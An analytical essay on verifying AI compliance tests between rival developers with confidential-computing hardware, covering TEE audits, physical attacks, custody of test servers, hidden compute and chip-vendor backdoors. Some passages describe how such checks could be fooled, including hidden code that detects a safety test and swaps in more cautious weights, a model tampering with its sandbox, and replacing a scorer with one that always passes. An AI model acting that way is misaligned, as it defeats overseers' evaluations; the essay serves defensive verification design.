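Apple, Meta and Google already run language models in protected hardware for the public. Their services are supposed to process messages and requests from people's phones without letting the company see the contents. Each company owns its model and wants to prove that it can't see users' data, so these services don't test the protection of weights against a rival. But they use the same measured boot, signed reports and encrypted sessions, and outside experts have examined them.

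Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extending the service from Apple's own chips to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA accelerators. Apple promises to publish every binary (the compiled program that a machine runs) and keeps a permanent public-style ledger of the hardware involved. To keep out administrators, it uses a confidential virtual machine and also treats the host's software as part of the trusted computing base, subject to the same checks. Two rivals sharing a server would be wise to check the host's software in the same way.

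The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's service uses AMD's technology to protect its processors. Google is both the vendor and the operator of its own accelerators, for which it claims security "comparable to a typical TEE". The security firm NCC Group (2025) reviewed the service and judged its coverage reasonable overall, but noted limits in a few components, including the attestation between the front end and the servers that run the model.

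The best evidence of what can go wrong comes from an audit of Meta's service for summarising WhatsApp messages. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that the firm found 28 problems before launch, eight of them serious. Exploiting them did not require breaking the chip's cryptography.

One flaw was that Meta's system loaded environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts, after taking the measurement. Someone at Meta could have set a variable called LD_PRELOAD, which makes Linux load extra code into a program, and used that code to copy every message to another server. The measurement would have stayed the same, so the attestation report would have passed. In a compliance test, the machine's holder could use the same trick to replace the scoring function with one that always returns "pass".

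Another gap was that Meta's measurement left out the ACPI tables, which the host uses to tell an operating system what hardware is present. A malicious host could have described a fake device with access to protected memory, and the virtual machine itself would have granted that access. An attacker could then have read messages or keys from that memory.

The audit also found errors in how the reports were checked. The WhatsApp app sent no fresh random value, so an attacker who had once stolen a session's keys could have reused that session's report indefinitely. The app also accepted the firmware version stated in the report without comparing it with AMD's certificate. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the official list of findings, adds that the servers running the language model didn't verify the accelerator's report.

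Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly before launch, and gave reasons for leaving eight minor ones. It now restricts the environment variables to safe characters and rejects dangerous ones, and its start-up code checks the ACPI tables. Trail of Bits regards the faults as implementation errors, not flaws in the idea of protected hardware. That seems right, but it gives a verifier only limited reassurance. Meta had strong commercial reasons to make the system secure, and its engineers still left holes by accident. A prover that wants to cheat could leave one on purpose and call it an oversight if someone found it.

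A complete launch measurement can also go out of date while the system is running. Gloria Z notes that an attacker who takes over the operating system after start-up could alter programs or settings without changing the measurement. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own sandbox, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt, but ordinary launch measurements don't work that way. Someone would have to add software that keeps checking the running system, and that software would itself have to survive the attack. It is safer to start a new virtual machine for each test and leave out everything the test doesn't need, such as remote login.

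Two different models can also share a hash if the test program hashes their weights in order but ignores how they are arranged. For example, the same twelve weights could form a table with two rows of six or three rows of four, and the two tables would compute different things. Trail of Bits found a related fault at Meta, whose hashes of private files didn't preserve the file structure. The developers' commitment should therefore cover the shape and order of the weights, their numerical format and the code that uses them.

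### Reading the code without seeing the secrets

The Chinese developer can't tell from reading the source code whether the machine is running it. The machine runs a binary, and compiling the same source code on different computers normally produces slightly different binaries because of timestamps, file order or library versions. To make a build reproducible, the software's makers remove these differences by specifying each compiler, library and build script by hash. Trask and colleagues observe that one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

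Few large systems have builds that outsiders can reproduce. Trail of Bits reported as a serious finding that Meta's virtual machine images were not reproducible, and in 2026 it still considered their reproducibility incomplete. In the Google trial, building the operating system required Google's private signing keys, so no outsider could repeat the build. Gloria Z writes that a common substitute is to have a trusted service such as GitHub Actions compile the code and sign a statement about it. Microsoft owns GitHub, so the Chinese developer would have to trust another American company. Compiling the code twice, once in each country, would be better.

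Reading the code is slow and expensive. NCC Group's review of the WhatsApp service, which was separate from Trail of Bits' audit, took 115 person-days, according to CyberInsider. Code also changes. The October 2026 version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes weekly releases of the basic virtual machine image to pick up the latest kernel updates. Two rivals can't repeat a review of that size every week. They could make the test program very small and freeze it between tests, reviewing only the security patches that affect it.

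Some of the code is secret, which is a more fundamental obstacle. The program that runs a model reveals the model's architecture and the tricks that make it fast, and developers guard these almost as closely as the weights. Meta gives researchers access to its binaries but keeps its models and system prompts private. It records only hashes of those in a log that Cloudflare maintains, so an outsider can tell that Meta has changed the model but not what the change does.

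Schnabl and colleagues run the model's code in a sandbox so that it can't interfere with the test program. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out sensitive passages of code. Software in the protected machine then confirms that the hidden passages use only approved functions, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. None of these functions can write to a disk or a network, so the hidden code can't leak the questions. Google's engineers found this part of the design too laborious to complete.

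Even a complete version would protect the questions much better than the accuracy of the verdict. A language model only adds and multiplies numbers, so approved functions can produce almost any behaviour. Hidden code could recognise a prompt that resembles a safety test and switch to a more cautious set of weights. To guard against this, the commitment should include the hidden code, and the US developer should have to release exactly what it tested. A model might still recognise tests after its release, but the Chinese developer can make that harder by writing questions that look like ordinary use.

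### The missing one per cent

Even a perfect test covers only the model that the US developer chose to submit. In Gloria Z's example, a developer secretly diverts 1% of a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations per second. The time needed to reach a total of T operations is

t = T / (f × N × r)

where f is the hidden share, N the number of chips and r the speed of each. The hundred hidden chips reach 10^24 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

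That figure assumes that the chips always run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, they would need 289 days. Still, the amount of computing at stake is substantial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, puts the training of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24. That Chinese model was near the state of the art in August 2025, and the hundred chips could match its training computation in just under a year at full speed. The draft also limits further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, which the chips would pass in 12 days at full speed.

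The limit strongly affects how complete the declarations have to be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four of them give numbers, and their strict limits on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. The table applies the formula to that range and to the draft treaty's lower limit on further training.

| Limit (operations) | Time for 100 hidden chips at full speed | Hidden chips needed to reach it in one year |
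|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (further training only) | 12 days | 4 |
| 10^24 | 116 days | 32 |
| 10^25 | 3.2 years | 317 |
| 10^27 | 317 years | About 31,700 |

With a limit of 10^27, hiding one per cent of this data centre hardly matters, and even the whole data centre would need more than three years to reach the limit. The Chinese developer has to account for all but 31 of the 10,000 chips if the limit is 10^24.

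Attestation reports from the other 9,900 chips won't reveal the gap. Each report covers only the software loaded into one confidential virtual machine. If the host starts a second one on the same server, with different software and other accelerators, the processor isolates the two, so the first one's report can't cover the second. This isolation also keeps the weights and questions secret. The host can also run the hidden job on a server with the protection turned off, which produces no report.

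*Verifying International Agreements on AI* outlines ways to make the set of reports complete. Every chip would have to run approved system software that signs a certificate for each job and keeps a count of the certificates in storage the holder can't reset. If the count is 500 and the US developer hands over 499 certificates, one job is missing. The certificates could also state how many chip-hours each job used, so that the verifier can compare the sum with the data centre's total capacity. In the example, the hidden job takes about 278,000 of 27.8 million chip-hours, or 1%. If 3% of the chips are normally idle or under repair, the developer could hide the job by reporting a slightly higher rate of breakdowns.

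A developer might also exaggerate the size of its honest jobs. Gloria Z suggests rerunning a random selection of them in protected machines to see how much computing they really need. She also suggests unannounced tests in which a chip must perform a quick calculation on the weights it is supposed to hold. If those weights had been replaced with another model's, the chip would respond too late. Power meters and separate monitoring devices could supply further evidence. Harack and colleagues conclude that states can't verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could within a few years if they made a serious effort.

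The two developers' original promise concerns releases, where the omission is somewhat easier to catch. In the last stage of the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the developer also serves its model to customers from protected machines. Each machine won't start unless the weights match the hash of a tested model, and it attaches a signed report to each answer. The Chinese developer could buy a subscription under another name and check these reports. It still wouldn't find an untested model that the US developer used only in its own offices or sold privately to a few clients.

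## Deciding who may hold the machine

If the US developer is the prover, the obvious place for the server that runs the compliance test is the developer's own data centre, because the weights are already there. But the prover would then also hold the server. Its administrators would control the server, its technicians could open the case, and a government that wants the model to pass could lend them a laboratory and specialists.

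Chip vendors designed their protection for cloud computing rather than for compliance tests between rival developers. AMD (2020) presented SEV-SNP as a way for cloud customers to protect their data from the cloud's administrators and from bugs in its software. A prover that hosts its own compliance test has an obvious reason to falsify the results, while a cloud company that hosts a bank's database has little reason to do so.

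### What the vendors leave out of scope

AMD assumes that the host's BIOS (start-up firmware), hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and device drivers are all malicious. AMD promises less protection against people with physical access. SEV-SNP protects memory removed from a switched-off server, but AMD's white paper lists attacks on a running server's memory as "out of scope". It describes these attacks as "very complex" and says they require a lot of local access and resources, both of which a prover has in its own data centre.

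Intel (2026) lists the secrecy and integrity of memory under TDX as protected against software attacks, where integrity means that nobody can alter the contents unnoticed. Against physical attacks, it rates the protection of secrecy as "Partial". It rates the protection of integrity as "No" in the default mode and "Partial" in a stricter mode that only some processors offer. A prover that holds the machine might therefore be able to read the verifier's questions or tamper with the verdict.

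*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" as in scope and "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. It leaves protection of data in the server's main memory to the processor's vendor, so a good accelerator can't make up for a weak processor. The accelerator's generation also matters, because Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, encrypts traffic between accelerators that the H100 does not encrypt.

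Vendors sometimes fix problems they never promised to fix. In December 2025 AMD released updates for a flaw that, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, required physical access and fell outside its threat model. AMD's feature list for its newest server processors, the EPYC 9006 series, includes "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" but doesn't specify which attacks these stop. Until AMD specifies the attacks, a verifier should assume that the old limits still apply.

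### Four findings from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers showed with TEE.fail that someone with physical access, control of the operating system and equipment costing under $1,000 could forge attestation reports from Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Intel, in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), both replied that such attacks were out of scope.

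The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported the DDRop attack in September. The attack required control of the server's software, brief physical access and a device costing less than $200. On Intel TDX, it could falsify the launch measurement. In its table, Intel had promised at most partial integrity against physical attacks for TDX.

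In November, The Hacker News reported on Mior, an attack that let someone who controlled an AMD server's hypervisor and BIOS make a signed report describe harmless software while other software ran (*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). AMD has responded with one firmware update dated August and another due to reach server makers in December.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that a client could verify a genuine machine while its connection ended at a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) reported that none of seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection prevented this, and that an IETF working group is adding formal verification to its standards.

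A company with a flagship model to sell can easily afford these attacks. The main obstacle for an outsider is access to the machine, which the prover already has. When TEE.fail became public, there was no evidence that anyone had used it outside a laboratory (The Hacker News, 2025). That is somewhat reassuring for cloud customers, but a prover that forged a report inside its own building would leave little evidence for others to find.

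AMD says it protects against attacks like Mior, but not against the two physical attacks. The researchers tested one recent processor and think two older generations may also be affected. The Chinese developer should refuse reports from all three generations until the servers have both updates, though it could accept reports from the older two sooner if AMD shows that they are safe.

Critics think the vendors' exclusion of physical attacks defeats the purpose of the technology. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Moore, a security veteran, makes the same complaint in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025), which also notes that the chipmakers recommend their products for servers in remote locations, where physical access is a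 top threat. The vendors have a reasonable defence for large clouds, because a cloud company guards its buildings and gains little by attacking one customer, but that defence fails between rival developers.

According to the same article, Meta replied that WhatsApp has extra protections to stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers. Such protections can keep out a stranger's machine, but they are much less useful against a prover whose machine is a legitimate part of the scheme.

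The prover may also learn something about the test questions without opening the case. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research showing that a malicious host could infer sensitive data from a confidential virtual machine by observing how it uses shared parts of the processor. Intel leaves it to the software inside the virtual machine to prevent this, and AMD's publication of the same title treats such techniques as out of scope. The Chinese developer should therefore assume that the US developer may know the questions once they have run on its server, and write new ones for the next test.

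### Comparing the custody arrangements

After an earlier weakness that Intel did not plan to patch, eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* advised organisations to restrict access to their servers. That is sensible advice for a bank, but it doesn't help a verifier when the developer being checked owns the building where the servers are kept. The two developers need an arrangement that also limits the owner's access.

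| Arrangement | Main cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's building, with seals and cameras | Inspectors at every installation and repair | Tampering during a gap in the record |
| Prover's building, with proof of location | Timing servers near the data centre | Tampering at the correct address |
| Verifier's building | Exposure of the weights to a rival | Theft of the weights, or a false "fail" |
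| Neutral company's building | Fees, and finding a company both accept | Bribery or state pressure on the host |
| Small cluster guarded by both sides | Guards and a shielded room | Hidden messages in the output, or a flaw inside the chip |

International nuclear inspectors have used seals and cameras for decades to watch equipment between visits. On a server, a seal would show that someone had opened the case, and a camera might show who. Seals and cameras are cheap compared with the servers, but people from both sides have to be present whenever technicians install or repair a server. That is manageable for a few test machines. A data centre with 10,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 1,250 servers. If one in twenty needs opening each year, both sides would have to send people to about sixty repairs.

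The record also has to be continuous. Schneier describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, so a camera failure lasting an afternoon would leave more than enough time for one. A stolen signing key keeps working after the thief closes the server's case, so the developers should retire a server after an unexplained gap rather than just repeat that day's test. Seals also do not prevent an administrator from misusing the hypervisor and BIOS, so both sides would have to install those together and lock the settings.

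Proof of location relies on the speed of light. A timing server that the verifier trusts sends the machine a random number, and the machine signs it and sends it back. If the reply takes time t, the machine can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within one millisecond puts the machine within 150 kilometres. The chip also needs time to sign, and if the verifier is unsure of that time by two milliseconds, the limit grows by 300 kilometres. The verifier therefore needs timing servers close to the data centre, which are inexpensive to rent.

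SC Media attributes the TU Dresden problem to a protocol that focuses on a server's software rather than its location, so a location check would help a little. It could expose a diversion to another continent, but not one to the next rack. Export-control proposals would use location checks to find smuggled chips, and a rough position may be enough for that. In a compliance test, a location check can't rule out tampering, because the machine is supposed to be in the prover's data centre, where the prover can tamper with it.

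Moving the server to the Chinese developer's building removes the danger of a forged "pass", since the verifier would only be deceiving itself. The verifier could still forge a "fail" to delay a competitor, or use the same physical weaknesses to extract the American weights. Theft is the worse risk because it can't be undone, whereas the developers can correct a false verdict by repeating the test elsewhere. Few provers would accept this arrangement for an unreleased model.

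A neutral cloud company is a more plausible host. Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, concluded in its *T-time attack analysis* that a newly reported attack on Intel TDX did not directly affect its products, because it trusted its cloud providers not to do anything malicious. Trusting a cloud company in this way would bring back the human intermediary the two developers wanted to remove, although this one would have to break into its own hardware to see the weights. A host with no links to either government may also be hard to find.

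### A small cluster with two sets of guards

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists infrastructure still to be built, including small clusters that both sides can physically secure, network taps and tamper-proof server enclosures. A jointly secured cluster gives each developer control over what it fears most. The Chinese developer, as verifier, controls what runs by choosing the servers and loading the software that both sides have reviewed. Because the US developer, as prover, controls what leaves, the room has no network connection and blocks radio signals. Nobody enters it alone, and American staff inspect everything on its way out.

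The cluster can be small even for a large model. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each occupies 2,000 gigabytes, enough to fill 25 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Four servers with eight accelerators each would hold it and leave some room for working data. The guards may take more effort to provide than the servers. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so keeping two guards from each side on duty takes about 17 people. For an occasional test, it would be cheaper to assemble new servers for a week and destroy their storage afterwards.

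It makes sense to put the cluster in the prover's country, and to build a second one in the other country for tests in the opposite direction, because either government could send soldiers to seize equipment on its territory. If the American government seized a cluster in the United States that held an American model, the Chinese developer would lose its questions and would know that the test was void. If the cluster were in China, a seizure would give the Chinese government the model's weights.

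The prover has to inspect the output because even a short message could leak the model. A digital signature is often 512 bits long, and dishonest software could hide other data in the part that looks random. Smuggling out the weights this way would take many millions of signatures. But the key to an encrypted file is commonly only 256 bits, so a verifier that already had the encrypted weights could decrypt them with a key hidden in one or two signatures. The US developer should therefore carry the encrypted file into the room itself and never send the Chinese developer a copy. It could also insist that the only output to leave the room is a single "pass" or "fail" on paper.

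When both sides are in the room, the verifier depends less on the chip's signature. Its staff can see which server produced the verdict, so a report forged on another machine is useless. But they can't see inside the chip, where a hidden flaw could still falsify the result or leak the weights to someone who knows how to exploit it.

Such a cluster could also check work done on machines that the verifier doesn't trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes rerunning parts of declared jobs on physically secured chips to see whether the declarations were accurate. Suppose the US developer declares what 10,000 accelerators did, minute by minute, and 1% of those minutes are false. The chance that n random checks find at least one false minute is

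P = 1 − 0.99^n

which reaches 95% at about 300 checks. If the chips are equally fast, a cluster of 32 accelerators needs a little over five hours to repeat one minute of the data centre's work, so 300 checks would take about 65 days. The repeated results must match closely, which is difficult because large models can give slightly different outputs on identical inputs.

### When a report from the prover's own machine counts

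The value of a passing report depends on how much likelier it is to come from an honest prover than from a cheating one:

L = P(passing report | compliant model) / P(passing report | non-compliant model)

Suppose a compliant model gets a passing report 95% of the time. If a cheating prover can forge one whenever it likes, the likelihood ratio L is about 1 and the verifier learns almost nothing from the report. If custody reduces the chance of a false pass to 5%, L is 19. A verifier that initially thought compliance and cheating equally likely should then be 95% confident, after a passing report, that the model complied. These percentages are illustrative, and the verifier has to make its own estimate of the chance of a false pass.

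The Chinese developer should therefore treat the report as evidence against deliberate cheating only if it has good evidence that the US developer was never alone with the server. Both sides should have watched the server arrive, recorded its keys and locked its BIOS and hypervisor, and the seals and cameras should show no unexplained gap since then. The firmware must also contain the fixes for published flaws that an administrator could exploit. If any of this is missing, the Chinese developer should treat the report as the US developer's own signed statement. The report can still reveal an honest mistake, but it can't show that the US developer is telling the truth.

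## Working out what the chip vendor and its government could do

Guards from both countries can keep the US developer away from the server, but the company that designed the server's processor can interfere without entering the room, and its government may order it to do so. A vendor has five powers over the scheme, and each calls for different precautions. The ratings in the table are rough judgements because no measurements exist.

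| Power | What the vendor would need | Chance of discovery | Cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify a false key | A few people with access to its signing system | Low | Very high if exposed, because every certificate under the same root becomes suspect |
| Sign altered firmware | A small team of engineers, and someone to install the result | Moderate, if both developers keep and compare the files | Very high if exposed |
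| Hide a function in the silicon | A design change years before sale | Low in testing, higher over the years as staff leave and talk | Very high if exposed, because no update can take the circuit out |
| Learn where chips are | Tracking software, or chips that report in | High | Low, once customers have accepted the software |
| Revoke keys or refuse service | An instruction to its certificate service | Certain | Some lost sales, fewer if a law compels it |

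### Forging a report with the vendor's own keys

A chip vendor can use a laptop to forge an attestation report, and needs only one false certificate for a processor that doesn't exist. The vendor doesn't alter any chips, so nobody can discover the forgery by examining them. It can also limit the fraud to one report about one model.

The forgery does leave one trace, the certificate signed by the vendor. If the agreement lets the Chinese developer demand to see the processor behind any report, and the US developer can't produce one with the right key, the certificate is evidence against the vendor. A public log of every certificate issued would also help, because the two developers could compare it with the list of processors they installed. Web browsers already require such logs for websites' certificates.

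None of this works if the vendor can compute a real machine's private key, as Intel apparently can with the PCK and AMD probably can with the VCEK. The forged report would then name a real processor and carry a genuine certificate issued years earlier. Probably only a leak from inside the company would expose the forgery.

A vendor could also forge a report by altering the firmware. A processor accepts firmware that carries its vendor's signature, so the vendor could sign a special build that reports whatever software hashes the machine's holder wants. AMD's signing key depends on the firmware's version numbers, not its contents, so a special build with the same version numbers as the public one would sign with the same key, and the verifier would see no difference. Intel's report includes a hash of the TDX module, so Intel would also have to alter the code that computes that hash.

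A government has already publicly tried to make a company sign special software. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write a version of the iPhone's operating system that would remove the limits on guessing one phone's passcode. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone.

Special firmware is easier to catch than a false key because somebody has to install it. Both developers can download the vendor's public release from different countries, compare hashes and install that copy together. The vendor would then have to send the altered version to all its customers, some of whom study firmware professionally. It might still avoid detection by adding a deliberate flaw that looks like a mistake, similar to the one that let the Mior attack make AMD servers sign false descriptions of their software. There is no sign that AMD intended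 that flaw.

### Hiding a function in the silicon

A vendor could also add a circuit that does nothing until it receives a secret trigger, and then falsifies a measurement, leaks a key or stops the chip. If the trigger is a particular 128-bit number, testing won't find it, because trying all 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities at 10^15 per second would take about 10^16 years. Someone would have to look for the circuit itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists matching a scanned chip to its design files as an unsolved research problem, and calls untrusted suppliers a severe security challenge for any scheme that relies on features inside AI chips.

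A hidden circuit is a poor way to forge reports, though, because the vendor could do the same in an afternoon with a false key. The vendor would have to plan the circuit years in advance, probably before anyone had drafted the agreement it was meant to defeat, and quite a few engineers might learn of it.

The circuit is more useful against a prover that keeps its machines on its own premises, because it travels with the chip. But a circuit that leaks data needs a way to send it out, and an isolated test room offers very few. A circuit that shuts the chip down needs only a trigger, which could arrive in an ordinary file.

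### Tracking chips with Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already has software that can roughly locate many of its accelerators. It announced the tool, later called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring the health of customers' chips. Converge Digest (2026) reported its free general release in May for the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A small program on each server sends data to a service in NVIDIA's cloud.

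On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would make its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for non-US "neoclouds", the newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). NVIDIA took less than a year to turn an optional feature into a requirement for a whole class of customers. It gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

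EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, and covers more than 100,000 accelerators. Voltgrid News reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the tool's accuracy at about 20 miles at best. At the speed of light, a round-trip timing error of about 0.2 milliseconds shifts the estimate by that distance. Accuracy of 20 miles is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

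The other data may reveal more than the location does. NVIDIA describes a dashboard that shows how heavily customers are using their accelerators, worldwide or by zone, with alerts about power and temperature. Anyone who has those figures can estimate the size of a training run. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 10,000 accelerators from a neocloud in Malaysia, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them at 40% for 90 days, for a total of about 3 × 10^25 operations. The developer might plan to declare that figure to its rival under an agreement but not want NVIDIA to have it first. The neocloud agreed to install the software and did not need the developer's consent.

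The tool provides much less information about people who avoid it. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told senators he believes smugglers are getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). A smuggler won't install the tracking program, and the requirement doesn't cover a Chinese developer that keeps its chips in its own building and off the internet.

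### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to detect advanced chips that end up in countries the United States wants to keep them from. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*), the Commerce Secretary would have to require, within a year of enactment, that every covered chip sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted it.

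A mechanism may rely on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the definition is broad enough to include periodic audits at the customer's site. Commerce would choose the mechanism. It would also have to set a rule for reporting any sign of tampering and any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that it is where it should be.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, compares the March text with the original. The original gave Commerce 180 days for both duties and one year to assess stronger mechanisms, while the March text allows two years for the assessment. Under the March text, Commerce "may" then require the stronger mechanisms within another two years, where the original had "shall". If the March text became law in December 2026, the basic requirement might not arrive until December 2027 and a stronger one until December 2030. A Chinese buyer therefore can't yet tell what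 a future American chip will have to contain.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill. Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives privately answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. This is one politician's recollection, but NVIDIA's announcement two weeks later makes it easier to believe, at least for approximate tracking.

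In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the bill and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the move (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December, negotiators had yet to release the final text, which may differ from the March wording.

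The tracking requirement covers only chips outside the United States, which may be its most important feature for the two developers. Another provision would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. It could help an American verifier look for undeclared computing overseas, but a Chinese verifier would learn nothing from it about a data centre in Virginia. An agreement between rivals would therefore need a matching record of chips that never left the United States.

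### Withdrawing certificates and refusing service

TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* reports that when NVIDIA first described its monitoring software, it said that there was no kill switch and that neither NVIDIA nor any remote party could disable its accelerators. That is reassuring to someone who only wants to train a model, but the compliance scheme depends on NVIDIA continuing to vouch for the chip. If NVIDIA revoked an accelerator's certificate, the accelerator could still run, but a rival would no longer have reason to trust its attestations.

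A Chinese developer could then keep every promise but be unable to prove it, and the US developer might treat the missing report as a violation. One order from the US government to an American company could make Chinese developers appear to be cheating. The government wouldn't have to hide the order, since governments often refuse technology to foreign companies.

The measures now before Congress show how suddenly the terms of supply can change. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act, one of the three bills in the defence package, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The US government still considers sales of the older H200 to China case by case, but NVIDIA has stopped selling it there. A Chinese developer that agreed to prove its compliance on H200s might therefore have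 trouble replacing any that broke.

The developers can prepare for much of this danger. The prover should buy spare machines, register them and store their certificates before the agreement takes effect. The developers should also make sure they can appraise an accelerator's report without calling NVIDIA's service.

Revocation is harder to plan for because the developers can't simply ignore it. The vendor may be withdrawing a key that someone has stolen. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The developers could apply the same idea to certificates. A revocation would suspend the machine, but the developers would exclude it permanently only after the vendor had shown both of them evidence of the theft.

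Foster wants to go further than tracking. Newsroom America reports that he plans a bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced accelerator, and a licence check before the chip could connect. Depending on the design, this could give the US government the shutdown power that NVIDIA says doesn't exist. It could also be a problem in the jointly guarded test room, where chips have no network connection for checking a licence.

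### NVIDIA's denial and the evidence for backdoors

In August 2025, after a Chinese regulator had summoned it over alleged security risks, NVIDIA published its fullest statement on hidden controls in its chips, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber, the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. NVIDIA denies that its accelerators contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and argues that they never should, because a secret control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology.

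The statement's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip offered strong encryption, but the government could get access through key escrow, where someone other than the user keeps a copy of the key. Researchers found basic flaws in the chip, and users lost confidence. In NVIDIA's view, the escrowed keys were a central weakness that an adversary could exploit.

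That is a good argument, and it applies to chip vendors too. A company that can compute its customers' attestation keys has something close to key escrow, although no law formally entitles the government to use it. A vendor's root key is also a central weakness of the kind NVIDIA describes.

NVIDIA's denial also concerns what is inside the chips, but a vendor can certify a false key without putting anything inside a chip. The statement could therefore be true even if a forged report passed all the Chinese developer's checks. The two developers should ask more specifically who can make the certificate authority sign a certificate, whether the vendor will publish every certificate it issues, and whether it would tell customers about a government order if the law allowed it to.

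No public evidence shows that NVIDIA, Intel or AMD has deliberately put a backdoor into these chips or forged an attestation report. Researchers have found many flaws, but there is no evidence that any of those described here was intentional. This lack of evidence is mildly reassuring about firmware, since outsiders can analyze it, and less reassuring about silicon, which few people can inspect. It is almost no reassurance about false keys, because they would leave so little to find.

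There is much better evidence that intelligence agencies are willing to use a vendor in this way. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments around the world, and had rigged many of its products. The operation lasted for decades. A Chinese verifier therefore has reason to take the possibility seriously with NVIDIA, although Crypto AG was a much smaller company owned by intelligence agencies, and its case doesn't show that NVIDIA is doing the same.

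### What a vendor would lose by cheating

A vendor that thought purely about money would forge a report only if

G > p × L

where G is what it gains, p the chance of discovery and L the loss if the forgery comes out. For NVIDIA, L is enormous. Its chips are in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and data centres all over the world, and customers everywhere would wonder what else it had signed.

The risk of exposure also grows with each forgery. If each has a 5% chance of being discovered, the chance that twenty all stay secret is only about 36%. A sensible cheat would therefore forge only rarely, when a great deal was at stake. So a verifier should find an American vendor's signature fairly convincing on a routine test, but least convincing for the one model that could determine who leads the field.

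Export controls have weakened one part of the deterrent, the threat of losing sales in China. Faisal reports that NVIDIA made $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips there last quarter, but has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. The company would still have to consider its customers elsewhere, though some of them might not mind much if the only victim was a Chinese laboratory.

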